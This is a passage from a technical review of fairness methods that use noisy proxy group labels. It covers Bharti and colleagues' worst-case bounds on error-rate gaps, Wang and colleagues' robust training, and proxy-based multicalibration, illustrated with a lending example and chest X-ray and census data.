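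Suppose the lender's proxy in the running example is wrong for 2% of people instead of 20%. Each proxy group then contains 100 misplaced people, so U₀ and U₁ are both 0.01. The true positive rates in the lender's file are 0.898 and 0.802, and the false positive rates are 0.394 and 0.106. Under conditional independence, the lender would divide the measured true positive gap of 0.096 by 1 − F = 0.96 and recover the true gap of 0.1. Without that assumption, it has to consider every way of choosing the 200 misplaced people.

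### The largest gap that fits the records

Among reliable borrowers, the classifier approves 2,245 of the 2,500 in proxy group 0 and 2,005 of the 2,500 in proxy group 1. Group 0's true advantage is largest if the 100 misplaced people in each proxy group are all reliable borrowers, and the classifier refused those in proxy group 0 and approved those in proxy group 1. Returning these people to their true groups gives 2,345 approvals out of 2,500 in group 0 and 1,905 out of 2,500 in group 1, a gap of 0.176. The opposite arrangement gives a gap of 0.016. So the lender knows that group 0's true positive rate is between 0.016 and 0.176 higher than group 1's. The same count for defaulters gives a range of 0.208 to 0.368.

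Bharti and colleagues' first theorem gives this range for any group sizes. For a given label, let n₀ and n₁ be the shares of all people who have that label and are in proxy group 0 or 1, and let R₀ and R₁ be the classifier's approval rates among them. Define

N₀ = n₀ − U₀ + U₁ and N₁ = n₁ + U₀ − U₁

M = n₀R₀ / N₀ − n₁R₁ / N₁

K = 1/N₀ + 1/N₁.

Then, measured as group 0's rate minus group 1's,

M − U₀K ≤ true gap ≤ M + U₁K.

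The size of the gap is at most the larger absolute value of the two ends of its range. N₀ and N₁ are the sizes the true groups would have if every misplaced person had this label. M is the gap measured with the proxy, adjusted for the change in group sizes, and it equals the measured gap when U₀ = U₁. U₀K and U₁K are the furthest the misplaced people could move the gap in each direction. K is large when few people have the label, because the same number of misplaced people is then a larger share of them.

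The limits are tight, meaning that some arrangement of the errors reaches them while fitting all the data, although Bharti and colleagues say such cases are unlikely. In the example, the gaps of 0.176 and 0.368 can't occur together, because that would require the same 200 people to be both reliable borrowers and defaulters.

### How accurate the proxy has to be

The theorem replaces conditional independence with a condition that the developer can check. For each label and each proxy group i,

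U_i / n_i ≤ R_i ≤ 1 − U_i / n_i.

Among people with a given label whom the proxy assigns to a group, those it misplaced there must not outnumber either the approved or the refused. Otherwise the worst case would require more approved or refused people than there are.

At 2% noise the condition requires rates between 0.04 and 0.96, and all four rates satisfy it. At 20% noise the range narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6, and all four fall outside it. Each proxy group has 1,000 misplaced people at that noise level, but proxy group 0 has only 300 refused reliable borrowers. In this example the condition holds up to a flip rate of about 5%.

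For sensible classifiers, the condition roughly requires the proxy to make fewer mistakes than the classifier for each label and proxy group, so a better classifier can make the condition fail. This happened when Bharti and colleagues used California census data, where the label was whether a low-income person had public health insurance and the proxy predicted sex. The classifier had so few false positives that the condition failed for people without insurance, and the theorem gave no bound on the false positive gap.

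Bharti and colleagues conjecture that the method could work without the condition, though with more complicated limits. A direct worst-case calculation at 20% noise supports this. If the lender knows only U₀ and U₁, the true positive gap could be as large as 0.417 and the false positive gap as large as 0.658. The actual gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, so these limits are valid but too wide to be very useful.

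### The correction with the best guarantee

The second theorem identifies the approval rates that give the smallest limit. The range of possible gaps has a fixed width, (U₀ + U₁)K, so the worst case is smallest when the range is centered on zero. This happens when

M = (U₀ − U₁)K / 2,

and the limit is then (U₀ + U₁)K / 2. If U₀ and U₁ are equal, the condition becomes R₀ = R₁, which is what the ordinary correction achieves when the lender uses the proxy in place of the true group. In the example with 2% noise, equalizing the rates between proxy groups lowers the limits from 0.176 and 0.368 to 0.08 each.

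If U₀ and U₁ differ, equal rates between proxy groups no longer give the smallest possible limit on the remaining gap, unless the shared rate q is one half. With a shared rate q, the limit is K times the larger of qU₀ + (1 − q)U₁ and (1 − q)U₀ + qU₁.

Bharti and colleagues therefore change the linear program. It still chooses the four probabilities that minimize the expected loss, but the equal-rates constraint gives way to

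n₀R₀′ / N₀ − n₁R₁′ / N₁ = (U₀ − U₁)K / 2, for each label,

where R₀′ and R₁′ are the proxy groups' rates after the correction. The program also requires the corrected rates to satisfy the accuracy condition. Everything remains linear, so the program is as easy to solve as the original.

(Both the preprint and the conference version print the program with N₀ and N₁ computed as n₀ + U₀ − U₁ and n₁ − U₀ + U₁, which reverses the adjustment. The signs here follow the second theorem and its proof. With the printed signs, the guarantee fails whenever U₀ and U₁ differ.)

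The accuracy condition also rules out refusing everyone, because a rate of zero lies below U_i / n_i whenever the proxy makes any mistakes. Refusing everyone leaves no true gap, but the formula doesn't account for this. The modified program therefore can't return the constant predictions that the ordinary one seems to have chosen for heroin and crack in the drug survey.

### An unbalanced proxy in the running example

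Suppose the proxy is still wrong for 2% of people, but all its mistakes put members of group 0 in group 1. It misplaces 4% of group 0 and no one from group 1, so U₀ is 0 and U₁ is 0.02. The errors are random within each label and group, but the lender doesn't know that.

| | Given classifier | Equal rates between proxy groups | Modified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the true positive gap | 0.120 | 0.138 | 0.080 |
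| Limit on the false positive gap | 0.409 | 0.099 | 0.080 |
| Actual true positive gap | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.062 |
| Actual false positive gap | 0.300 | 0.016 | 0.000 |
| Error | 0.200 | 0.260 | 0.269 |

The modified program leaves proxy group 0's true and false positive rates at 0.900 and 0.400, and sets proxy group 1's to 0.841 and 0.415. Only proxy group 1 contains misplaced people. If all 200 of them were reliable borrowers who were refused, returning them to group 0 would raise group 1's true positive rate and lower group 0's. If they were all reliable borrowers who were approved, the opposite would happen. The program makes these two cases equally bad by setting proxy group 1's true positive rate below proxy group 0's.

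With this protection, the true positive gap is 0.062, whereas simply equalizing the rates would have left a gap of 0.005. The error is also slightly higher.

### Simulated classifiers, soccer players and X-rays

Bharti and colleagues first tested the program on simulated data with three features, one of which determined the group. They generated 1,000 classifiers with slightly different weights and used a proxy that was wrong for 4% of people. When the proxy's errors were balanced, with U₀ and U₁ both about 0.02, the ordinary and modified corrections gave nearly the same results, as the theorem predicts. Both lowered the limits on the two gaps to about 0.15 or less. When all the errors were in one direction, the modified correction gave much lower limits than the ordinary one, which raised the limit on the false positive gap above that of the uncorrected classifier.

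The most realistic test used CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One neural network predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and another predicted the patient's sex from the image. The second network was wrong for 2.3% of X-rays, classifying men as women in about 0.8% of all X-rays and women as men in about 1.5%. A hospital could use the method to guarantee a limit on the true positive gap without having recorded anyone's sex. Over 1,000 resamples of the test data, the modified correction lowered that limit from about 0.10 to 0.06, with a small increase in the expected loss.

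The limit on the false positive gap is far weaker. Calculated from the published rates, it is roughly 0.3 even after the modified correction. Only about a sixth of the X-rays showed no abnormality, so patients whose sex the network misjudged could account for a large share of those X-rays. A hospital concerned about sending healthy patients for unnecessary tests therefore learns little from this guarantee, even though its proxy is almost 98% accurate.

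The same problem appears in the census data, where the sex predictor was wrong for 7% of people and the published figures imply a limit of about 0.4 on the true positive gap after the modified correction. In two tests on soccer players, which used the same prediction task as Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, the modified correction gave lower limits than the ordinary one, but some rates barely satisfied the accuracy condition.

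### A better guarantee or a smaller gap

Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary correction can leave smaller true gaps than theirs, so readers might prefer it. They respond that a developer can't observe the true gaps and can compute only the limits, which their method minimizes. The table for the running example shows the same pattern for true positive rates.

This answer is persuasive for a developer who has to guarantee a limit on the gaps. If a regulator requires both gaps to be below 0.10 and relies on the first theorem's limits, the lender with the unbalanced proxy passes with the modified program, whose limits are 0.080, but fails with the ordinary correction, whose limit on the true positive gap is 0.138. The answer is less persuasive for a developer who only wants the gap to be small, because the worst case requires all the proxy's mistakes to fall where they widen the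 gap most. Where independence is plausible, as when a proxy uses height and the classifier uses grades, the ordinary correction is probably the better choice.

The comparison also overstates the risk of the ordinary correction. Bharti and colleagues' first theorem treats the corrected classifier like any other, so it allows for the possibility that the classifier refuses all 200 misplaced people in the running example. But the ordinary correction reverses 31% of refusals in proxy group 1 at random, regardless of a person's true group. About 61 of the 200 would therefore receive loans, and the true positive gap couldn't exceed 0.089. That is well below the 0.138 in the table and the given classifier's 0.120, and low enough for the regulator if it accepts this closer count. The same reasoning lowers the modified program's limits from 0.080 to 0.074, so its guarantee is still better, but by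 less. Part of the damage that the ordinary correction seemed to do in the simulations may have the same explanation.

*Beyond Internal Data* also reports a range. It tests its method by splitting complete datasets into simulated internal and external parts and comparing the range with the true value. Xin and colleagues suggest such ranges as an alternative to relying on a proxy alone, and recommend treating proxy-based tests as a diagnostic tool rather than a definitive measure of discrimination.

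### Training against every plausible grouping

Wang and colleagues apply worst-case reasoning to training a new model. They measure how much a noisy group differs from the true one using the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event. A model that satisfies a suitably scaled fairness constraint in the noisy group can violate it in the true group by at most this distance. When the noisy and true groups are the same size, the distance is at most the group's flip rate.

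In the running example with 2% noise, the distance is at most 0.02. Because this is a share of the whole group and only half of each group would repay, a group's true positive rate could be 0.04 below the overall rate. With two groups of equal size, the gap between them could then be 0.08, the same as Bharti and colleagues' limit. Wang and colleagues' result has no accuracy condition, so it also applies to poor proxies, though it gives little information about them.

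They propose two ways of training a model that satisfies the constraints for the true groups. The first requires the constraints to hold for every distribution within the stated distance of the noisy group. The second is less cautious and uses the probability that a person in each noisy group truly belongs to each true group, which the developer can estimate from a small dataset that contains both. It requires the constraints to hold for every way of dividing the people with each label and prediction among the true groups that is consistent with those probabilities. With two groups, these probabilities carry the same information as U₀ and U₁, so the second method is close to a training version of Bharti and colleagues' correction. It also works when the noisy and true groups are different kinds of category, such as country of residence and language spoken at home.

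Wang and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the second method converges to a nearly optimal model, but that version requires an optimization step that may be impractical. They give no such proof for the version they tested.

They tested both methods on the Adult census data, with three racial groups and a constraint on true positive rates, and on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, with three education levels and constraints on both true and false positive rates. To simulate noise, they moved a random 10% to 50% of people into a different group. Ordinary training on the noisy groups increasingly violated the constraints for the true groups as the noise grew. Both robust methods satisfied the constraints on average at every noise level, but they made more errors than ordinary training, and the distance-based method made the most.

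Nearly all of that extra error comes from not knowing the groups. With the true groups, satisfying the constraints raised the error on the Adult data only from 0.1447 to 0.1459 and made almost no difference on the credit data. But the experiments use random noise, which is the easiest case. With two groups, a developer can handle it just by tightening the tolerance, as Lamy and colleagues do. The experiments therefore show how much error the protection adds, but they don't cover the case where it is most needed, when the proxy's errors depend on the prediction.

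Training also requires access to the features and the model. A lender that receives only a yes or no from a vendor can use Bharti and colleagues' correction but not Wang and colleagues' methods.

### Calibration instead of equal error rates

In 2025, Bharti, Yi and Sulam, with Mary Versa Clemens-Sewall, extended the approach to a different idea of fairness in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*. They argue that equal error rates can be the wrong goal. Breast cancer is more common in older women, so equalizing false positive rates across age groups might cause doctors to miss more cancers in those women. The alternative is to require predicted risks to be accurate within each group.

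Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average in every group, and multicalibration requires the same at each level of predicted risk. The groups can overlap, so one model can be checked for women, for Black patients and for Black women. For a model f that outputs a risk, and a group g that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, the multiaccuracy violation is

|E[g · (f − Y)]|.

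The violation for a true group is at most the violation for its proxy plus the smaller of e and √(e · MSE), where e is the proxy's error rate and MSE is the model's mean squared error. The two violations can differ only because of people the proxy misclassifies, and each of them adds at most 1 to the difference before averaging. The bound does not require conditional independence or a minimum accuracy, and it also holds for multicalibration.

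The developer can lower the limit by improving the model's calibration for the proxy groups. The algorithm finds the proxy group and risk level where predictions are furthest off, changes those predictions to the observed rate, and repeats. These changes cannot raise the limit if the adjusted model's largest violation across the proxies is smaller than the original model's smallest violation and its mean squared error is no higher than the original's.

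| Data and model | Missing attribute | Limit before | Limit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income in California, decision tree | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance in California, decision tree | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs in 127,118 chest X-rays, decision tree on image features | Sex and race | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The decision trees were badly calibrated initially. On the same X-rays, a linear model and a neural network already had limits of 0.11 and 0.12, and adjusting them further made almost no difference. Most of what remained came from the proxies, which misclassified up to 9.2% of patients as White or not White.

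These limits look much better than those for equalized odds, largely because the violation is averaged over the whole population, including people outside the group. A group that makes up 5% of the population can never have a violation above 0.05, however wrong its predictions are. A limit of 0.13 therefore guarantees nothing for groups smaller than 13% of the population, which probably include several of the groups tested, such as Black women. Equalized odds divides by the size of the group, so its limits become very wide for small groups.
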